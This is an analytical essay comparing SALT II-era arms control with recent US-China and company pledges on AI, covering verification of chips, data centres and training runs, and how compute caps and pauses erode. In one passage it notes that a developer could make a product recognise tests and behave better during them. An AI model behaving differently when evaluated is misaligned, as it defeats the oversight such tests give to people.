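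The separation Bessent described could help the pledge last, since a dispute over chips would not automatically release either side from it. But Beijing may not accept that separation. Reagan added conditions to his SALT promise, and Xi could just as easily add conditions about chips to an AI promise, especially one he has never stated in public.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs seem likely to dominate the meeting, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. A written version of the military pledge, or a Chinese statement confirming it, would still be the easiest way for the two leaders to show that they made it. Until then, the Shenzhen pledge is too vague and too new to count as evidence of restraint.

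### Promises by companies

Companies have made more specific promises than governments, and have had longer to keep or break them. Their record is an imperfect guide to what states would do, because a company can go bankrupt if it falls behind, answers to courts and investors, and may have its main rivals in the same city. But like the superpowers, the companies have been promising restraint to competitors they don't trust, with nobody to enforce the promises.

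#### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft and publish what their models could and could not do. None of the commitments limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a company may use.

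In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a detailed checklist based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for conduct the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a violation. Some companies may guard their weights well but say nothing about it, because describing the defences in detail would help thieves. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. The low average also partly reflects the inclusion of companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which were not building the most advanced general-purpose models.

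The scores show how hard it is to verify a promise that doesn't include reporting. Two years after the first companies signed, careful outsiders could not tell whether most of them were keeping their commitment to protect their models from theft. That commitment would matter most to a rival government, because a country can't restrain its AI in any lasting way if others can steal the models it has already built.

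#### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, come much closer to a limit. Each company promised to publish a policy that defined the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The first signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, and the total later rose to 20.

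The companies set their own thresholds, so each decides how strict its promise is. They were to publish their policies by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. By the end of 2025, the research organisation METR had found published policies from twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had made separate safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024.

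Disputes about compliance have followed the same course as the argument over Soviet missile tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments don't name anyone to decide who is right, and unlike SALT II, they don't provide a commission for discussing the dispute.

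No company has announced that it abandoned a model because of the Seoul promise. That might be because no model has crossed an intolerable threshold, or because companies adjust the thresholds when a model comes near them. Anthropic has publicly changed its requirements, which gives the second explanation some support.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep pace with the models' dangers. No other company made as clear a promise to stop. At first, Anthropic did not make the promise conditional on what competitors did.

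Anthropic's policy had some effect. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic kept the revised version of its promise, much as Reagan extended his SALT policy on new terms in 1985.

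By late 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without comparable ones. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. Conditions like these reverse the logic of the SALT pledges. Carter offered to hold back as long as Moscow did, which gave Moscow a reason to reciprocate. A company that reserves the right to match the least careful developer gives that developer no reason to change, unless the developer values the company's caution for its own sake.

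In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pause pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic's pledge lasted two years and five months, and the company never announced a pause under it. This is the best evidence so far on unratified restraint in frontier AI, and it is unfavourable. A company that had made safety part of its reputation gave up its most demanding promise as competition grew, before the promise had required it to pause. Observance of SALT II lasted longer, even after the treaty's ceilings began to force the US government to make choices.

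A conditional promise between governments would not necessarily fail in the same way. Nobody else had promised to stop alongside Anthropic, so pausing would have meant losing ground to everyone else. Kaplan's reason for abandoning the pledge is as much an argument for reciprocal promises as against restraint. The episode shows that one developer is unlikely to hold back alone for long, and the same is probably true of one country.

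#### Matching promises on evaluators

In September 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments that were closer to parallel unilateral statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for developers to "pace the frontier". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that OpenAI would match this. The companies signed no agreement, and neither gave the other power to enforce its promise.

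Antitrust law gives companies their own reason to prefer separate statements. Competitors that agree to develop less may be sued, while a company that announces its own policy runs less risk. Carter and Brezhnev faced a different obstacle, but their solution looks similar.

The promises on evaluators give them access but don't limit what the companies may train. Embedded evaluators could still fill a gap in the White House and Seoul commitments, which provided no one outside a company's management who could see whether it was keeping its promises. Much will depend on whether the companies can dismiss the evaluators and how freely the evaluators may publish what they find. The same holds for the auditors in the White House Accord that both companies signed later that month. No Chinese developer has made a matching promise, and after barely ten weeks the arrangement is too new to count as evidence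 for or against restraint.

### The pledges beside SALT II

| Commitment | Does it limit anything? | Can outsiders see compliance? | Does it depend on the other side? | Has it faced a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, as observed 1979–86 | Yes, numbers of launchers and bombers | Mostly, by satellite | Yes, both governments said so | Yes; the United States retired submarines, then broke a ceiling |
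| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Only who decides on nuclear use | No | Not stated | No known test |
| Military AI declarations, 2024 and 2026 | Principles only | Hardly | No | China declined both; the United States declined the second |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | Meetings yes, unreported incidents no | Mutual by design | No known use of the channel |
| Shenzhen military pledge, 2026 | Unclear; American versions differ | No | Unclear; China has not confirmed it | No |
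| White House company commitments, 2023 | No limit on development | Partly, from what companies disclose | No | Yes; average score just over half |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Yes, but each company sets its own thresholds | Partly | Not originally | Late and missing policies; no announced halt |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–26 | Yes, its own development | Partly | Not at first | Dropped before any announced pause |
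| Evaluator promises, 2026 | No, they give access | Not yet clear | OpenAI's promise matches Anthropic's | Too new |

The largest difference between SALT II and the AI pledges governments have made to each other is that SALT II set many numerical limits and the pledges set none. When the United States deployed its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, the American and Soviet governments both knew the same day that it had exceeded a limit. If an American or Chinese commander let an AI system choose targets, the two governments might not agree that the Shenzhen pledge exists, and even if they did, they could argue indefinitely about whether he had broken it.

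The commitments lack numbers partly because the talks are new. American and Soviet negotiators needed years to agree on the text of SALT II, whereas the US-China dialogue on AI began in September. Early US-Soviet agreements were modest too. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited missiles, and nobody could have judged from the hotline alone whether SALT would follow. The incident channel also limits nothing, but it is too early to call it a failure for that reason.

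But time alone won't produce a limit. The United States entered the SALT talks willing to cap its own forces, and neither government has yet offered to limit its own frontier AI. Nor has either accepted a duty to give notice of large training runs, which would be a smaller concession. Each notice would include a figure that the other side could compare with what it already knew about the sender's chips and data centres.

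## What each side could check about missiles and can check about AI

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with SALT II without sending inspectors to each other's bases. Each relied on its "national technical means," which The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes as a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. They could check from outside because the negotiators had chosen to limit things that are hard to hide. Most of what an AI agreement might limit happens inside buildings, on machines that do many kinds of work.

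### How SALT II made missiles countable

The SALT ceilings applied to launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because each side could monitor launchers, as Lowenthal (1982) explained in *The START Proposal*. A silo takes months to build and never moves. Submarines return to port, and bombers park in the open, but a finished missile can be hidden in any large shed.

A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the treaty used a counting rule, "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". American radars and receivers followed Soviet test flights and recorded how many warheads each missile released. Satellite photographs showed the type of launcher it used. If the missile had multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted towards the MIRV ceilings, whatever it held. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, testified that a new missile needed 20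 to 30 test flights before its owner could rely on it, so a country could hardly bring one into service without the other side observing its tests.

Such a rule overcounts warheads. Lowenthal considered a later treaty that limited warheads and assumed that every missile carried the most it had ever been tested with. The 550 American Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. They had been tested with seven, so the rule would have counted 3,850. SALT II mostly avoided this problem because its ceilings didn't count warheads.

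Other rules made weapons recognisable from above. The treaty text published by NTI required B-52s that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different on the outside from those that didn't. The US Air Force added curved fairings where the wings of the missile-carrying B-52s met the fuselage. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead and MIRVed missiles looked too similar, so the treaty counted every silo there as holding a MIRVed missile.

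The two governments also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. The treaty banned deliberate concealment, including covering silos with shelters that would impede checking. But it didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The two sides were to update a shared count of their forces, in ten categories, at every regular session of their joint commission. Each could compare the other's figures with its own photographs.

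### What stayed uncertain

Lowenthal noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiable" because nobody could check a treaty with certainty. They spoke of adequate verification and graded their confidence from high to very low. In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1979) concluded that American agencies could monitor most of the counting limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons were much harder to monitor, although the committee expected the agencies to monitor most of them with at least moderate confidence. It had only low confidence in monitoring some provisions, which the public version doesn't name.

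The agencies had earlier failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would fit the much larger SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos, which got round a safeguard that Washington thought it had secured in SALT I.

Early in 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had followed Soviet missile tests soon after launch. Time's *The fate of SALT II may depend on "verification"* reported that Joseph Biden, then a senator, predicted verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate. The Carter administration released data showing that it had tracked a Soviet SS-18 test without the Iranian stations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*. The data were more reassuring about counting warheads than about measuring the missile, because tracking a flight is easier than working out how much the missile can lift.

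Two campaigners, Paul Bennett and Charles Kupperman, debated the loss in *The Battle Over Verification*, published in a newspaper that July. Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that bases in Turkey, a large radar in the Aleutian Islands and satellites could largely make up for it. Kupperman, of the hawkish Committee on the Present Danger, replied that photographs could not reveal the range of a cruise missile or the contents of a building, and that SALT did not limit how many missiles and warheads the Soviet Union produced and stockpiled. Bennett probably exaggerated when he claimed that the satellites could pick out a golf ball. But Kupperman's best examples concerned weapons that SALT II limited loosely or not at all, so they did little to undermine the case for the main ceilings.

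The treaty's test for a new type of missile was more vulnerable to measurement error. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 per cent in size or weight, but *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical study of the period, reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 per cent. If analysts estimated an old missile's volume at 100 units, the true figure could be anything from 90 to 110. A successor of exactly 105 units could then be anywhere from 5 per cent smaller to 17 per cent larger than the old missile. This uncertainty helps explain why the argument over the SS-25 dragged on.

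These gaps mattered less than critics claimed because a small violation could not change the balance between two forces of more than 2,000 launchers and bombers each. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* argued in February 1979 that the United States could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating, a lower standard than detecting all cheating. Lowenthal pointed out that the margin for error shrinks as forces get smaller, because fewer hidden weapons could then upset the balance.

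### What outsiders can see of AI

An AI agreement could limit several different things, and a rival's chance of checking them from outside varies widely.

| Item | What outsiders can learn alone | What needs the host's cooperation | What no method yet shows reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location and rough size of large, undisguised sites | Inspection of rooms and equipment | That no hidden or scattered sites exist |
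| Chips | Approximate totals from sales and supply chains | Counts on site, cameras, chips that report their location | Where every chip already sold is now |
| Power use | Size of the grid connection and cooling plant | Meter readings for each rack or chip | Which computation used the power |
| Training runs | Little, apart from leaks and espionage | Logs, and re-running samples of the work | That scattered sites are not training one model together |
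| Algorithms | Published research and the performance of released models | Confidential review of training code | How efficient a rival's secret methods are |
| Model weights | Only weights that developers publish | Tests on secured computers; control of data leaving a site | That no secret copy exists |
| Deployment | How public products behave | Records of which models ran and on what | That nobody is using a model secretly or on a small scale |

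Outsiders know less about the items further down the table, which are less physical. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as the neutron measurements taken by the INF Treaty's missile sensor. They find no equivalent for detecting whether an AI system will do harm. This is true of models' behaviour but less true of hardware, since an inspector can count chips and read a power meter.

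In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large computing sites between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big and fixed, like silos, but they have many legitimate uses, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers and a military programme on the same day.

Chips are the most promising thing to track because few companies can make advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. But there are far more chips to count than there were launchers under SALT. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly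 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be about 0.25 per cent of that year's shipments. The same percentage of SALT II's ceiling of 2,400 launchers would have been six launchers, which would have mattered little to either side.

Algorithms and weights leave almost no trace outside a building. A rival can judge them from published research and released products, but a developer can keep its best model for internal use. Tests of a released product can also mislead, because a dishonest developer might recognise the test and make the product behave better during it. Baker and colleagues add that testing a product doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

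### What a large training run looks like from outside

A simple calculation shows how much an observer could learn. Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Suppose also that a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and that a real training run achieves 40 per cent of this. With N chips, the run takes

10^26 / (N × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400) days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the results are:

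| Chips | Time for the run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 140 MW |

All three runs use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so a cheater can choose between a small site that runs for longer and a large one that finishes quickly. The speed and power figures are round assumptions, and newer chips would shorten the times, but the trade-off is the same for any chip.

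A site drawing 140 MW uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It needs a substation, heavy power lines and a large cooling plant, which satellites could photograph during construction, long before the run began. A 14 MW site is much less conspicuous because many ordinary factories and data centres draw as much, but observers would have most of a year to find it before the run ended. If intelligence agencies needed two months to notice that something was wrong, they would have about 230 days left to respond to the smaller site, but the larger site's run would have ended a month before they noticed.

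Distributing the work weakens this trade-off. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw only 7 MW per site, and together they would also finish in 29 days if developers could link them without losing efficiency. In practice, slow connections between sites would add some time. Scher and Thiergart still suggest monitoring even relatively small data centres because of this possibility.

The larger problem is that outsiders can observe a site's capacity but not how it is being used. A 100,000-chip data centre can look the same from outside whether its owner is answering customers' questions or training a model. SALT II solved a similar problem by assuming the worst about every silo. The same assumption would be far more restrictive for AI. A site of that size could complete twelve prohibited runs a year, and a rule that counted every data centre capable of a prohibited run as a violator would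 ban much of the civilian industry.

Estimates of capacity are still useful for judging how fast a rival could break out of an agreement. They would also help verify a simple limit on the size of data centres or on the total number of chips in a country, although neither government has proposed such a limit and both are encouraging data centre construction.

### Six ways to check large-scale AI

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, examine how states could monitor work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, they divide the task into four questions:

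- Did the declared computing work happen as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Are there any hidden clusters of chips?

Excellent checks on three of the four questions would be worth little if inspectors neglected the fourth, because a cheater would exploit whichever one they were worst at answering. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself. States would combine several in case one failed.

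One layer uses security features inside the AI chips, which would keep signed records of the programs they ran. Inspectors could check these records without seeing the secrets behind them. Some chips already have limited versions of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot project with Anthropic. But security researchers have repeatedly defeated such protections on small budgets, and a government would have far more resources. Flaws in a chip's design usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Washington and Beijing would also each worry about chips made by the other's suppliers.

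Two more layers would place separate devices around the chips, so that verification doesn't rely on the chips being inspected. Network taps would sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signals, and a trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to check whether the results matched. The inspecting country would supply and guard that computer, while the host would control what information left the building.

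Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips, but the most thorough taps would require new networking hardware. Precise measurements might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Several of the mathematical problems also haven't been fully solved. Even a working system would have a margin of error, so it might miss a small share of undeclared work.

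The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These are closest to ready because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues don't know how reliable these methods would be, since a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully vetted people. Automation may also reduce the number of staff who know what a project is doing.

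In a US-China agreement, verification methods that depend on people would probably work better against the United States, where secrets leak more easily. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence, and a formal whistleblower programme would require Beijing to let inspectors talk regularly and privately with engineers like this.

### Inspectors as a substitute for missing technology

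Scher and Thiergart organise their survey by what governments might want to know. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the equipment and install cameras to make sure none of it leaves. They could start immediately if the host admitted them. In a high-tech alternative, the chips would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in their replies would reveal roughly where they are. This would avoid site visits, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself.

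Ruling out a large training run is harder. Inspectors would first set aside sites that could not take part in one, then account for the working hours of the remaining chips until too few unexplained hours were left for a violation. Limiting the connections between chips is one of the more practical ideas. A group of 128 chips might have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code, but it requires physical access to the site, and the host would have to accept chips that are less useful to it.

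They also describe a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and checks what the chip is doing. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

To test a finished model, both governments could approve a testing program in advance and run it on protected hardware that reveals only the result. The developer would have to prove that the model it submitted is the one it actually uses. The results would still be only as good as the tests, and the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities is at an early stage.

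Most of the methods in the survey need years of research before anyone could use them. But Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements soon if they had to, because inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. They assume strong political support and the participation of the countries being monitored. Those are demanding assumptions for an agreement that appeals mainly because governments can make it without much domestic approval.

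### Progress in 2026

Published progress in 2026 has been modest. The clearest technical advance concerns secrecy. Daley describes how researchers measured the information leaked during six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. He cautions that this doesn't show a whole inspection system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

Daley also argues that better technology can make an agreement harder to reach. Arms controllers have long known that the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. With AI, the inspecting state can store records that seem harmless and analyse them later with more powerful models. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. The host fears this and restricts access. Opponents of the agreement then point to the remaining uncertainty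 and demand more inspection, which alarms the host further.

Daley proposes that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies test verification systems together before official positions harden. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit evaluators, which could provide some practical experience, although it is much easier for companies to admit outsiders they have chosen than for China to admit Americans.

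### Whether an informal promise can secure access

Under SALT II, each side could do most of the checking without the other's consent. This seems to have been a decisive advantage over any AI agreement, though the difference is not absolute.

SALT II did depend on some cooperation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the treaty improved American monitoring, because without it the Soviet Union would have been free to conceal much more. Both sides mostly had to refrain from actions such as covering silos or interfering with satellites. The monitoring that needed the least cooperation held up best under political hostility. Cooperation broke down over the restriction that was hardest to apply, which allowed each side to encrypt test data only if this didn't impede verification.

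AI monitoring would not depend entirely on consent either. Baker and colleagues think national intelligence is the one layer of monitoring that states may be able to use unilaterally. The United States also has information about advanced chips sold abroad, at least while US companies design most of them. Satellites were the main source of evidence on SALT II's central limits, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement for AI, because the images can't reliably answer any of their four questions.

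Governments have sometimes granted intrusive access under an unratified promise, as Iran did under the 2015 nuclear deal. This is the best evidence that informal promises can secure access, but Iran also gained relief from sanctions in return. It already had a binding safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency too, so the inspectors had a legal basis and decades of experience. AI has no such agency, and neither the United States nor China is under comparable pressure to open its laboratories.

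American law is another obstacle, because a president can't simply order private laboratories and data centres to admit Chinese inspectors. Congress passed a law in 1998 to let international inspectors visit private American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Similar visits to data centres would probably require a new law or the companies' agreement. An unratified commitment could therefore avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote but still need Congress to authorise inspections.

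Governments that can't agree on access can limit only what they are able to check from outside. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Testing continued underground for decades. Similarly, if an AI agreement covered only what satellites can detect, much of the competition could move to activities they can't detect.

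### Promises that need little checking

Governments can also make promises that don't depend on inspections. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by sharing information instead of setting limits. Daley considers an agreement to give advance warning of large training runs, which he calls weaker than a cap but useful. Each side could continue development and would be less likely to be surprised by the other. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent would still have reason to refuse, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

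SALT II required each side to give notice of certain missile launches, including any planned to fly beyond its own territory. Radars and satellites could detect the launches, so each government could tell if the other had failed to give notice.

A promise to give notice of AI incidents would be harder to check. China might not know who was behind an intrusion by an American AI agent, and it might never hear of an agent that caused trouble only inside an American laboratory. The two governments can still make such a promise informally, because neither would be much worse off than before if the other sometimes broke it. For the same reason, keeping it would be little evidence that they would also keep a promise to show restraint.

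Notices of training runs would give the other side specific claims to check. Suppose China announced a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 29 days at a site where American analysts saw enough power for only 10,000 chips. At the speeds assumed above, the site could do just a tenth of the work in that time. The analysts would then ask whether China had faster chips, a second site or a mistake in its notice. If China never announced a run, the analysts would have only what their own intelligence agencies could find.

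## How quickly an AI limit goes out of date

As training methods improve, developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. A notice that a developer will use 10^26 operations to train a model therefore means something different each year, and a cap at 10^26 allows more capable models over time.

Missile limits went out of date far more slowly. Carter endorsed the MX missile in June 1979, the month he signed SALT II, and the first ten became operational in December 1986, a few weeks after the United States broke the treaty's ceilings. The new missiles took seven and a half years to field and went into silos that had held older ones, so they didn't add to the number of launchers. Even by Reagan's highest estimate, the number of Soviet warheads, which the treaty didn't cap, only about doubled in seven years.

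### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's 50 per cent time horizon. It is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reports that in its first data set, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

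Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best model when the forecast was made, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. At the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

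A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also mostly have answers a computer can check. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

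Horizons are shorter in companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI's in-house horizon is therefore a few hours at most, well below what METR's software tests suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. He makes a good case that the benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, but the success rate still doubled in seven months, which is fast by the standards of arms control.

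Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's horizons accelerated less, by 40 per cent, from October 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

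The most worrying evidence for a compute cap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes its main finding. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

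Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Finke puts China's lag behind the United States at around seven months, but the size of the capability gap also depends on the pace of progress. If American progress doubles in speed while the lag stays at seven months, the gap doubles too.

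### A fixed cap loosens by itself

Suppose an agreement caps the compute for a training run, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor r each year. After n years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken r^n times as much compute at the start. The table shows this multiple for three rates:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
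| 1.8-fold | 3 | 19 | 82 |
| Threefold | 9 | 243 | About 3,800 |
| Sixfold | 36 | About 7,800 | About 690,000 |

If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold each year, a cap that lasted as long as SALT II was observed would, by the end, permit models that needed about 3,800 times the permitted compute when the cap was set. If it falls sixfold each year, the cap would after two years permit models that originally needed 36 times the permitted compute.

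Both rates are rough. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a gain of slightly less than threefold a year. Their confidence interval runs from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares the rise in capability with the compute used to train each model. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them, and any error carries over into the rate. The highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, 60-fold a year, would loosen a cap by a factor of 3,600 in two years.

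A cap could also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it, because researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments, and some methods pay off only in large models. AI that helps with research speeds those gains up. To see by how much, suppose compute and efficiency had each been growing threefold a year, or ninefold together, and that benchmark scores rise by the same amount with each ninefold increase. Doubling the pace of progress would then take two ninefold increases a year, or 81-fold growth. If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. METR's finding doesn't establish efficiency growth near that rate, because it covers one company's scores on well-defined tests, and part of the gain may come from spending more compute on each answer. But if most of the speed-up comes from better methods, a cap on training compute would do little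 to slow it.

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency rises, but a lower cap is harder to check because inspectors would soon have to look for computer rooms instead of giant data centres. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to permit no more capability than at the start. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 chips drawing 1.4 MW could complete a run of that size in under eleven months. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 over the same period, and the same chips would need less than three months.

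### Why a pause becomes easier to break

A complete pause avoids this problem because nobody may train a more capable model, however efficiently, but it still goes out of date. Gan models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which both stop capability research but continue safety research.

The follower in Gan's model improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

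During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a secret programme that starts a year later can work twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 catches up with the paused leader in 5.74 months instead of 12. This leaves the leader less time to respond, and that time shrinks even faster if the leader needs time to restart its own programme.

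A shorter window requires better monitoring. Let c, t and p again stand for a country's payoffs from mutual restraint, unanswered cheating and open racing. Suppose monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the window lasts w months. The chance of exposure in time is then 1 − e^(−mw), so a country complies if

c ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))p + e^(−mw)t.

Solving for m gives the monitoring needed:

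m ≥ ln[(t − p) / (c − p)] / w.

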